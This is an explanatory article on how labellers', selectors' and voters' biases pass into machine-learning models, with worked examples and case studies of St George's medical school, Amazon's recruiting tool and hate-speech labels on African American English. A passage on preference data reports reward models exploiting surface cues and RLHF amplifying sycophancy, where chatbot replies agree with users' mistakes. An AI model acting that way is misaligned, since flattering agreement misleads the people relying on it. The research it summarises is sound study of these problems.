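# How human bias enters training data through labels and feedback, and whether explanations can reveal it

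## How a trainer's judgement becomes a model's behaviour

Machine-learning models learn much of their behaviour from human judgements. Paid workers label photographs and messages, managers and officials leave records of whom they accepted or refused, and chatbot users vote on which of two answers they prefer. If these people treat one social group worse than another, a model that imitates them can do the same, in far more cases than any one person could handle. Some researchers have proposed explanations as a remedy, because people who can see why a model decides as it does, or what it learned from, may recognise the bias and correct it.

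A trainer is anyone whose judgements a model learns from, including people who never meant to train one. Bias is a systematic difference in judgement tied to a group or feature that should not matter for the task. Prejudice is bias that comes from an attitude to a social group. A loan officer may refuse women out of dislike, or because of a belief about how often women repay, and it can be hard for an observer to tell which. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022), a study of human evaluators in micro-lending, calls the first preference-based bias and the second belief-based bias. A model that learns from the officer's refusals receives the same data either way. Passed-on bias is the part of the trainers' bias that reappears in the model's behaviour.

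### Learning from labelled examples

The basic technique is supervised learning. A developer collects examples, describes each by its features (such as an applicant's exam marks or the words of a message) and attaches a label, the answer the model should learn to reproduce. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, step by step, to bring its outputs as close as possible to the labels. The model can then produce answers for unlabelled cases.

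Suppose 100 applicants have identical records and the trainer approved 82 of them. A model that outputs a score between 0 and 1 fits those labels best by giving each applicant 0.82. This score estimates how often the trainer would approve such a person. It equals the chance that the person deserves approval only if the trainer judges fairly. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) formalizes this by assuming that each example has an unbiased label that nobody observes, and that the label in the data comes from an agent who intends to be accurate but may be biased.

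### Three routes into the data

Human judgement reaches a model by three main routes: developers reuse decisions that people made for other purposes, they pay people to label examples, or they collect ratings and votes on a model's answers. (A system can also learn from behaviour that it records without anyone giving deliberate feedback.)

Past decisions are often the easiest labels to obtain. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives the example of a firm that trains a résumé-scoring model on its hiring manager's past scores, so the manager's bias enters the labels. Biased decisions do not always produce a model with the same bias, because much depends on what the developer trains the model to predict. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows this with a mathematical model of police searches. Officers search a pedestrian when the apparent chance of finding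 contraband passes a threshold, and biased officers set a lower threshold for Black pedestrians. A model trained to predict whether an officer would search someone inherits the bias. A model trained to predict whether a search would find contraband, using only data on people whom officers searched, can reverse it. The lower threshold brings many innocent Black pedestrians into the data, so the model learns to rate their risk lower. This reversal requires that officers act on cues missing from the records and honestly record what they find. It can disappear if the developer counts everyone whom officers did not search as carrying nothing.

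When a developer commissions labels by hiring people to sort examples into categories, those people's attitudes can shift where they draw the line. Cui, Berg and Amodio describe a direct test of this in the undated project page *Racial Bias in Facial Recognition*. Online workers labelled faces by race and rated how warmly they felt towards several racial groups. The main analysis used the 953 White workers. The researchers trained two models of identical design, one on labels from the more prejudiced workers and the other on labels from the less prejudiced. The low-prejudice model classified 85.1% of Black faces correctly, compared with 72.7% for the high-prejudice model. Accuracy did not differ significantly for White, East Asian or South Asian faces. The researchers tested each model against labels from its own group of workers, so part of the gap could reflect less consistent labelling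 among the more prejudiced workers. However, in a test on computer-blended faces, the high-prejudice model began to classify faces as Black at a lower proportion of Black features, which suggests that the boundary itself moved.

Ratings and votes matter most for chatbots. Developers gather preference data, which record which of two answers a person chose as better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that people make these choices under time pressure and within a culture, and that they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. From the choices a developer trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. The standard formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, connects scores to choices:

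P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that only the differences between scores matter. The scores reflect whatever people responded to when they chose, which may not be quality.

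Suppose voters compare pairs of equally accurate answers, one flattering and one plain, and choose the flattering answer 60% of the time. The scores that fit these votes are higher for the flattering answer by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. As votes accumulate, random mistakes cancel out, and so do equally strong opposing tastes, but a bias that voters share remains, and more votes only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that exploit surface cues because those cues do predict which answers people chose in the preference data.

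Small biases can also shift votes and scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgement shifts under strain. If a fifth of the votes come from such raters, and strain makes them 15 points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall vote for that kind of answer moves from 50% to 53% and the score difference changes by about 0.12. These inputs are illustrative, and the size of any such effect in real preference data is still unknown, but the same arithmetic applies to any shared bias of that size.

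The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. This last step can enlarge the bias. In the idealised mathematics, it multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(d/w), where d is the extra score and w is the weight of the penalty. If d is 0.12 and w is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, examined this process for one bias, agreement with a user's mistakes. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the whole procedure.) They took questions in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers repeatedly sampled several replies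 and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment demonstrates the amplification but does not trace these reward models' bias back to particular voters, a link the paper derives mathematically. According to the derivation, counting majorities is not enough, because a lopsided vote implies a large difference in score. A few correcting replies that voters prefer overwhelmingly can therefore outweigh many narrow wins for agreement.

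### A worked example: the postcode

The simplest precaution against a model inheriting human bias is to delete the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which decisions should not depend. But bias can still get through because the permitted features that remain may be proxies, meaning they carry information about the protected attribute.

An apprenticeship scheme receives applications from two groups of equal size, A and B, with the same share of qualified people in each. The trainer, a past selector, approved every qualified applicant from group A but only 80% of those from group B, and refused everyone unqualified. The selection gap (the difference between two groups in the share who receive a given decision) is therefore 20 percentage points among the qualified. The developer deletes the group column but keeps the applicants' qualifications and postcode, which is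 either North or South. 90% of group A live in North, and 90% of group B live in South.

| Postcode | Qualified applicants who live there | Share whom the trainer approved | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90% A, 10% B | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.98 |
| South | 10% A, 90% B | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.82 |

A qualified member of group A has an average score of 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.964, and for group B it is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.836. The average gap is 12.8 points, so deleting the column removed only about a third of the bias. The bias now also affects somewhat different people, since a qualified member of A who lives in South scores 0.82 and a qualified member of B who lives in North scores 0.98. The gap grows with the strength of the proxy. It would be 5 points if postcode matched group 75% of the time, and 19.2 points if it matched 99% of the time.

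The effect on applicants depends on how the scheme uses the scores. If it accepts everyone who scores above 0.5, all the qualified applicants get in and the gap disappears, which makes the model fairer than its trainer. If it instead fills places from the highest score down, and there are too few places even for the qualified applicants from North, every place goes to that postcode. Group A then gets 90% of the places and group B gets 10%, although group B made up 44% of the trainer's approvals.

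The 0.5 cut-off is also less safe than it looks, because the example assumes that the data show clearly who is qualified. Blum and Stangl analyse the case in which good records predict ability imperfectly. If biased labelling leaves fewer approvals than refusals among a group's applicants with good records, the rule that best fits the data refuses them all. Suppose that only 60% of applicants with good records are qualified in both groups, and that the trainer can tell which ones but still refuses one qualified B in five. The score for a good record is then 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.588 in North and 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.492 in South, so the same cut-off refuses everyone in South.

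Experiments on real datasets show a similar dependence on proxies. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed 20% of the positive labels in a disadvantaged group to negative, trained models on the altered data, and tested them on unaltered labels. They measured the gap between groups in the share of positive cases a model recognised. For women and men in Adult, an income dataset, the gap rose from 0.08 to 0.21. In a set of chest X-rays, it rose from 0.01 to 0.09. In Folktables, an employment dataset with race as the protected attribute, it stayed at 0.05. The remaining features predicted sex very well in Adult and the X-rays, but predicted race only weakly in Folktables. When the researchers removed the strongest proxies one at a time, the altered labels did less damage. The researchers altered labels at random, which real trainers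 may not do, so the figures illustrate the mechanism better than they estimate its usual size.

### Why a test on the same labels misses the bias

Developers normally test a model on examples held back from training. If the same trainer labelled those examples, the test measures agreement with the trainer. Suppose there are 1,000 qualified applicants, 500 from each group, and the trainer's labels approve 500 As and 400 Bs. A model that approves all 1,000 contradicts the labels 100 times and scores 90%. To score 100%, a model would have to copy all the trainer's decisions, including the 100 refusals. The postcode model's scores also look faultless, because the held-back labels approve 98% of qualified applicants from North and 82% of those from South, as the model predicts.

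*ABCFair* (2024) found this effect in a dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. The models were trained on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against those labels, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when measured against the unbiased ones.

A fairness check may not help if it relies on the same labels. Equal opportunity, a common check, compares the share of qualified people the model approves in each group. A developer who has only the trainer's labels must treat the people the trainer approved as the qualified ones. That works tolerably if the trainer refused qualified Bs at random, because the 400 approved Bs then resemble the 100 refused. Blum and Stangl rely on this when they prove that a model forced to satisfy equal opportunity can recover the unbiased rule, provided, among other things, that the groups are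 equally qualified. Suppose instead that the trainer refused every B from one school, which only Bs attend. A model that copies this pattern approves everyone the trainer approved in both groups, so the check finds no gap even though the model refuses a fifth of the qualified Bs. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a hiring system with this weakness, in which a company predicts performance reviews and then checks for fairness against the same reviews.

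### Unrepresentative samples and badly chosen targets

Trainer bias is easy to confuse with an unrepresentative sample, in which the labels may be fair but one group supplies too few examples. Cui, Berg and Amodio studied the sampling problem separately from their work on prejudice. A model trained on mostly White faces labelled blends of Black and White faces as White until they were about 70–80% Black, while a model trained on a balanced set switched labels much closer to the halfway point.

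Ceccon and colleagues found far weaker effects. Even when they removed the disadvantaged group from the training data, the gap rose clearly in only two of eight comparisons. Blum and Stangl's analysis suggests a possible reason for the difference. A model can learn a rule that suits both groups from either one, so missing examples do harm mainly where the groups need different rules, as they may in face recognition. Adding examples can correct an unrepresentative sample, but if a biased trainer labels them, it also adds biased labels. When Ceccon and colleagues altered a fifth of the positive labels, leaving out the disadvantaged group gave a slightly smaller gap than including it did in six of the eight comparisons, though most of these differences were within the variation between runs.

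A badly chosen target is a separate fault. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes how health systems used predicted medical spending to find the patients in greatest need. This led them to pass over Black patients, whose poorer access to care kept their costs below those of equally sick white patients. Medical authors often call this fault "label bias", as *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* does, although it can occur without any trainer judging anyone unfairly.

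### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is any display meant to show why a model decided as it did or what it learned from. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes explanations that summarise a whole model from those that account for a single decision. A set of readable rules can summarise a whole model. For the apprenticeship model, the rules would be: qualified and from North, score 0.98; qualified and from South, score 0.82; unqualified, refuse. Feature attribution explains a single decision by listing how much each input feature raised or lowered the result. For a qualified applicant from South, it would show that the good record raised the score by a large amount and that the postcode lowered it by 0.08 from 0.90, the average for qualified people.

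A training-data display shows the examples the model learned from, either as an overview of the whole set or as the past cases that most influenced a given decision. In the apprenticeship scheme, it could show refused applicants from group B beside approved applicants from group A with equally good records, but only if it included the group column that the developer deleted. The votes in a preference dataset are too numerous to read one by one, but they can be summarised. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) describes a method that finds recurring differences between paired answers, such as the use of emojis, and estimates from the votes which of them people favour.

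A bias chart shows the size of the unfairness itself. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) propose a design in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, where a vertical line marks how far the model leans towards one group, a horizontal bar for each feature shows that feature's contribution, and a pop-up note describes the practical effect. They propose calculating each bar by shuffling that feature's values at random among the applicants, measuring the model's bias again, repeating this several times, and subtracting the average result from the original bias. Shuffling the postcodes of the qualified apprenticeship applicants would reduce the average gap in scores from 12.8 points to about zero, so the postcode's bar would account for the whole gap.

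### Four steps from an explanation to a fairer model

An explanation can make a model less biased only through four steps, and success at one does not guarantee the next. The explanation must show the bias, a person must notice it, that person must judge differently as a result, and the model must change in response to the new judgements.

Even a complete and accurate explanation can fail to reveal bias. The three rules for the apprenticeship model are both, yet a reader who does not know who lives in South will see only a preference for one district. Alikhademi and Drobina (2021), in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, reviewed prominent explanation tools and found that many lacked features that could be critical for detecting bias. They also warn of "fairwashing", in which an explanation persuades people to trust a biased model. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial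 Intelligence (AI)* (2026), explanations that approximate a model after the fact cannot reliably certify that it is fair when outsiders can query the model but cannot inspect it.

People may also look at the evidence and fail to notice the bias, as most participants did in experiments with skewed training data that Neuroscience News reported. Those who do notice may leave their decisions unchanged or make them worse. For example, a selector who learns of the 20-point gap could close it by rejecting a fifth of the qualified people in group A, which would help nobody in group B. Displaying the model's recommendation also introduces anchoring, in which seeing a suggestion pulls a person's judgement towards it.

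Better judgements change a model only if they are used to adjust or retrain it. Teso and colleagues describe several ways to do this. In EluciDebug, an email sorter, users see which words the program relies on and can raise or lower each word's weight. Other systems turn users' corrections into new training examples, or add a penalty during training for relying on a feature that the user has ruled out. Overriding a biased recommendation improves that one decision but does not change the model. Retraining can also have little effect if the old labels stay in the data. Suppose the apprenticeship scheme holds 10,000 past decisions on qualified Bs, 80% of them approvals, and the reformed selector adds 1,000 new ones, all approvals. The approval rate for qualified Bs in the training data rises only to 81.8%.

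## A medical school program that copied its selectors

In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's law against racial discrimination, found that St George's Hospital Medical School in London had discriminated against applicants by race and sex. Its main evidence was a computer program that selected applicants for interview. A member of staff had fitted the program to the choices that the school's selectors had made in earlier years. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, described the findings soon after the inquiry ended.

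### Fitting the program to the panel

St George's received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. It interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed. In a year with 2,000 applicants, 1,500 would be rejected on paper and about 150 after interview, so the first reading of the forms settled most cases. Academic assessors did this reading by hand until Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor, began writing a program for it in the 1970s. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and hoped to make selection fairer by giving every applicant the same test.

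Franglen did by hand roughly what a learning algorithm now does automatically. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, quote the Commission's description of his method. He observed the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to match them, using academic performance and whatever else the selectors treated as relevant. To match their results closely, he gave negative weights to being female and to being "non-Caucasian". A modern system could learn similar weights without anyone entering them or knowing they existed. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a Council of Europe study, treats the school's old admission files as the program's training data.

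In 1979 the program and the human assessors both graded that year's applicants. Lowry and Macpherson report a correlation of 90–95% between the two sets of grades, while IEEE Spectrum says the program agreed with the panel 90 to 95% of the time. Correlation measures whether the grades rise and fall together, which they can do without matching. If IEEE Spectrum's description is right and the results were decisions to interview or reject, the figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the panel 75% of the time. The school's administrators took the result as proof that the program could replace the selectors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial screening.

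The program was tested against the decisions of the panel it copied, and a test against a trainer's own labels cannot reveal the trainer's bias. The Commission's inquiry found that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. If the panel would have rejected the same people, removing the program's penalties for sex and race would have lowered its agreement with the panel.

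Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program merely reflected bias "already in the system". The Commission also concluded that it replicated discrimination the selectors were already practising. The agreement figure supports this only loosely. Disagreement on 5% of 2,000 applicants is 100 people, more than the 60 in question, so the program could have been somewhat harsher or milder than the panel towards women and minorities and still have reached the same level of agreement. Stronger evidence is that Franglen arrived at the penalties by adjusting the program to follow the selectors' choices.

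### The points for name and sex

The national application form did not ask about race, but this did not protect applicants, because the program used surname and place of birth as proxies to class each one as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score and that women lost three points on average.

Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect of these penalties on a single applicant. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls seeing an administrator, William Evans, enter application forms into the computer in November 1986. Collier noticed questions on the screen about the applicant's sex and ethnicity. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When the same applicant was entered as female and non-Caucasian, the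 score was 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the school would interview the applicant with a score of 19 but reject the same applicant with a score of 37.

The difference of 18 points equals the sum of the two reported penalties. In simplified form, the program calculated:

score = points for everything else + 15 (if the name is non-European) + 3 (if the applicant is a woman)

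The real rules must have been more complicated, because the three points for women were only an average. But the formula shows why a large penalty did not exclude everyone who received it. If the school interviewed people who scored 30 or less, a man with a European name could have up to 30 points for everything else, a man with a non-European name up to 15, and a woman with a non-European name up to 12. An applicant with 10 points for everything else would get an interview regardless of name or sex, and one with 40 never would, so the penalties could change the outcome only for applicants in between.

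This helps to explain how St George's could apply such a penalty and still have a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The harm was still considerable. Sixty applicants are 3% of 2,000, but the school interviewed only about 500 people a year. At the usual rate, about 42 more of those 60 would have received offers each year.

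It is unclear from the numbers why the selectors marked these applicants down. Lowry and Macpherson mention two beliefs that might lie behind discrimination in medicine: that women will want time off for their families, and that some overseas doctors speak poor English. They argue that the second could not excuse St George's, because everyone who applied on the national form would have known English well.

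### Why the Commission could prove it

The day after seeing the two scores, Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission. They had recently published an article accusing several other London medical schools of racist and sexist selection, but had no comparable proof. A school's share of minority students is hard to interpret without knowing the share among its applicants, which nobody could obtain at that time.

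Better data on applicants would not have settled the matter either. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to British medical schools in 1990 to find out whether minorities were less likely to get in, and why. The Independent later reported on research which found that 18 of 27 medical schools had "disadvantaged" minority applicants, but the researchers called racial discrimination a "possible, but not proven" explanation. Such statistics compare different people, who may differ in ways that the records do not capture.

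At St George's, the Commission could read the exact rules the program used to calculate scores, so it didn't have to rely on a simplified summary that might have left something out. The program would also score the same form any number of times, so Collier could change only the applicant's race and sex. Nobody can run that test on a human selector, who will remember the first form. IEEE Spectrum observes that discrimination was rampant in British universities at the time, and that St George's was caught only because it had written its biases into a program.

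Amazon ran into a similar problem with models whose rules nobody had written. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes a team at the company that began in 2014 to build software that gave job applicants one to five stars. The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations, taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms, and trained them on résumés from a ten-year period, most of which came from men. The models had no short list of penalties to read, and feature attribution tries to recover something like one from an opaque model. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and they favoured verbs more common on men's résumés,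 such as "executed". Amazon neutralised the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that the models would not sort people unfairly in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017, when the tool was also recommending unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. The evidence is thinner than at St George's because it comes from five anonymous insiders, who gave no figure for the size of the penalty. It also does not separate prejudice among past recruiters from a shortage of women in the training data. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

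### Why readable rules went unchallenged

The St George's program screened every applicant for about four years, during which anyone with access could have run Collier's test in minutes. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 Evans, who operated the program, told his manager that it discriminated. According to an internal memo, the manager told him to keep the matter confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it".

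Other staff became concerned about the lack of diversity among successful applicants. IEEE Spectrum reports that they reviewed the program and noticed that it counted name and place of birth. Franglen, the program's designer, reassured them that these rules came from data on previous admissions and would have only a marginal effect. The rules did come from that data, but this only explained how the bias had got in and didn't justify keeping it. His claim about their effect was false for anyone near the cut-off. The reviewers relied on his account, though they could have discovered the error by entering the same applicant twice with a different name or place of birth.

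Collier had been suspicious for some time but could not see the rules. When he interviewed applicants, he saw a handwritten number on each form and guessed that it had decided who was invited. The number gave no hint of how much of it came from exam results and how much from a surname. He wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected its students, and received one reply, which did not address his concerns. In a corridor, the dean told him that he would not understand the program. (IEEE Spectrum gives a different account of the discovery, in which Collier and Burke heard about the internal review. Collier writes that he knew nothing of the program until he passed the open door.)

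Collier recalls that most of his colleagues ostracised him for speaking up, and that he was told he had lost any chance of becoming a professor. Years later the school made him a professor, and he eventually received a public apology. A junior administrator such as Evans had less protection.

The Commission criticised the staff because many had no idea what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report the bias. According to IEEE Spectrum, many staff also saw the machine as unquestionable. The Commission recommended that everyone involved in selection that uses a program should find out what is in it, that no one person should have sole responsibility for any stage, and that selectors should be trained about the risk of discrimination. It also recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin, so that schools could compare the people they accepted with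 the people who applied. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that minorities would have to identify themselves on the form for their own protection, but without that information a school could check its results only by guessing from surnames, as the program had done.

The Commission found that the school had broken the law but decided against serving a non-discrimination notice, a formal order. St George's cooperated with the inquiry, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. If the estimate of up to 60 a year held for all four years the program was in full use, as many as 240 people lost an interview because of their name or sex.

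## Offensive-language labels and African American English

Social media companies use classifiers, models that sort items into categories, to find abusive posts. Developers train many of them on posts that paid workers have labelled as hateful, offensive or harmless. Unlike the St George's program, these classifiers usually have no short list of penalties. The workers often see a post without knowing who wrote it, so they may mislabel posts in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans, in which some words that outsiders take as insults are harmless. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) traced this problem from the labels to the classifiers, then tested whether workers would label the same tweets differently if they knew the author's likely dialect or race.

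### From the labels to the classifiers

The researchers studied two widely used datasets. In the first, workers had labeled 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. In the second, workers had labeled 99,996 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none. Tweets don't record their author's dialect, so the researchers estimated it from word use, with a statistical model that others had built from 60 million tweets and census data on race. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) explains that the model gives each tweet a probability of belonging to each of four varieties, including AAE and "white-aligned" English.

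The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely workers were to label it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the first dataset) or abusive (0.35 in the second). The correlation was much weaker for the most serious labels, at −0.06 for hate speech in the first dataset and 0.14 for hateful tweets in the second. The correlation for hateful tweets fell to 0.05 when the researchers left out tweets containing a reclaimed form of a racial slur.

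These correlations do not prove that the workers misjudged any tweets. The first dataset came from a search for tweets containing terms listed in HateBase, an online database of hate speech vocabulary, and workers labelled 77% of the tweets offensive. Such a search may bring in an unusual selection of AAE tweets.

Sap and colleagues next trained a classifier on each dataset. They counted how often each classifier flagged tweets that the workers had not, and ran it on two other collections of tweets, one sorted by estimated dialect and the other by the race that users had reported in a survey.

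| Measure | First classifier ("offensive"): AAE or Black authors | First classifier: white-aligned English or White authors | Second classifier ("abusive"): AAE or Black authors | Second classifier: white-aligned English or White authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged among tweets to which workers had not given that label | 46.3% | 9.0% | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability of the label, 56 million tweets by dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% | 24.6% | 11.4% |
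| Average probability of the label, 5.4 million tweets by author's race | 20.0% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The last two rows indicate bias only if tweets from both groups are equally offensive on average, which the researchers assumed but did not test. The first row does not need that assumption because it measures the classifier's errors against the workers' labels. If the workers were also too harsh on AAE, the true rate of false alarms was even higher.

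An ordinary accuracy test would have hidden this disparity. The first classifier matched the workers' labels on 94.3% of AAE tweets, compared with 87.5% of white-aligned ones, so it seemed to perform better on AAE even though it treated that dialect worse. Its accuracy on AAE is consistent with the earlier AAE figure only if workers had labelled at least 87% of those tweets offensive. A classifier can score well on such data by treating the dialect itself as a sign of offence, while wrongly flagging the few tweets that are harmless.

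The pattern also appeared beyond these two datasets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found that they tended to predict abuse at substantially higher rates in AAE. Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API, Jigsaw's public toxicity scorer. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in AAE, 95%.

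However, classifier results cannot show how much of the harm began with the labellers. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that even with perfect labels, a model may learn and amplify a chance association between a dialect and abuse. Isolating the labellers' part requires keeping the tweets the same and changing what the labellers know.

### Telling labellers about the dialect

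Sap and colleagues did this with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, chosen to cover both dialects and all the types of label. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered two questions about each tweet: whether it seemed offensive to them, and whether it could seem offensive to anyone. They could answer yes, maybe or no. The tweets appeared in three versions, with a separate group of workers for each and five answers per tweet:

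- 110 workers saw only the tweet.
- 143 workers also saw a note giving the dialect that an AI system had detected.
- 81 workers instead saw a note giving the author's likely race, such as "A Twitter user that is likely Black/African American tweeted".

For the tweets in AAE, the share of "yes" answers fell in both groups that saw a note.

| Question | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Race shown |
|---|---|---|---|
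| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The researchers tested the differences by scoring each answer as 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. When workers were asked whether the text could offend anyone, the average score fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either note. The averages matched because the race note produced fewer "yes" answers but more "maybe" answers than the dialect note. When workers were asked whether the text offended them personally, the race note lowered the average from 0.33 to 0.25, while the smaller fall with the dialect note was not statistically significant.

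Besides the notes, workers in both of these groups read that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, with examples of words that are harmless in AAE. The experiment therefore tested information about the author together with advice on how to use it, so it can't show the effect of a dialect label alone. The researchers acknowledge that workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The instructions for the race version added to this pressure by warning that people whose answers were very different from what the researchers were looking for might be offered less work in future. The paper describes the groups as distinct but does not say that workers were randomly assigned to them, although a similar share of each group, between 72% and 77%, was White.

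It is also unclear how many of the changed answers were improvements. Nobody had established which tweets were harmless, and some workers may have excused real abuse because they believed the author was Black. Asking fluent speakers of the dialect to judge the same tweets would have helped show which changes corrected mistakes and which excused abuse.

Even so, this is a rare direct test of whether information shown during labelling changes biased labels, and the information reduced the bias without workers being asked to notice it. The notes gave a fact about the tweet that the standard task leaves out, and didn't mention earlier labels or the workers' own attitudes. This suggests that part of the gap came from missing context, which is easier to correct than prejudice.

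The researchers did not report training a classifier on the new labels, so it is unclear whether the change in labels would have affected a model's predictions. The 1,351 tweets are only about 1% of the two datasets, so a developer would probably need to show the notes throughout the labelling to see much difference.

### The labellers' attitudes

Prejudice, as well as missing context, could explain part of the gap. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) examined whether labellers' beliefs were linked to their ratings. In one study, 641 people in the United States each rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were in AAE, five expressed anti-Black views in mainstream English, and five contained swearing but neither AAE nor anti-Black views. The participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including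 items from the Modern Racism Scale, a standard questionnaire that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

The higher people scored on racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts, a strong correlation of −0.57. For the posts in AAE, the correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was only 0.09. Differences in belief accounted for about a third of the variation in racism ratings for the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. Racist beliefs had no significant link with how offensive people found the AAE posts, and Black and White participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them.

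A second study was closer to ordinary labelling. It had 173 people rate 571 posts, with two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black participants rating each post. Conservatives, and people who valued tradition more, rated posts in AAE as somewhat more offensive. People with stronger racist beliefs also tended to do so, but this link narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of these posts contained vulgar words, so people may have been reacting to the swearing as well as the dialect.

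The evidence that prejudiced labellers let anti-Black abuse through is much stronger than the evidence that they penalise AAE. Later summaries tend to omit the difference in size between the two effects. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), for example, reports that labellers who scored high on racist beliefs were more lenient on anti-Black posts and harsher on AAE, as if the two findings were equally well supported.

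It is less certain whether such attitudes reach a model. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared Perspective API's scores for the anti-Black posts with the participants' ratings of racism. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers called this a pilot study, and it shows a resemblance between the software's scores and the ratings of people who had not supplied its training labels. Cui, Berg and Amodio tested the question more directly in facial recognition by training separate models on the labels of more and less prejudiced workers.

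### Screens, order and first language

Hate speech labels also depend on how the questions are presented, which has little to do with annotators' attitudes. Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, describe an experiment in which 1,007 people each labelled the same 20 tweets. Some chose between hate speech, offensive language and neither on a single screen, while others answered separate questions about hate speech and offensive language in turn. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, report that people labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech on the single screen, 46.6% when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% when the offensive language question came first. In the last version, people who answered that a tweet was not offensive never saw the hate speech question, which may explain part of the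 difference.

The order of the tweets mattered even more. People labelled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, but only 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. They seem to have judged each tweet against the ones before it.

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that draws this work together, reports that participants whose first language was not English labelled significantly fewer tweets as hateful than native speakers did, although all of them lived in the United States. Beck suggests that recognising hate speech requires a grasp of slang, irony and cultural references. A lack of that knowledge is also a plausible reason why people unfamiliar with AAE misread it. In a later study, labellers became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as the task went on.

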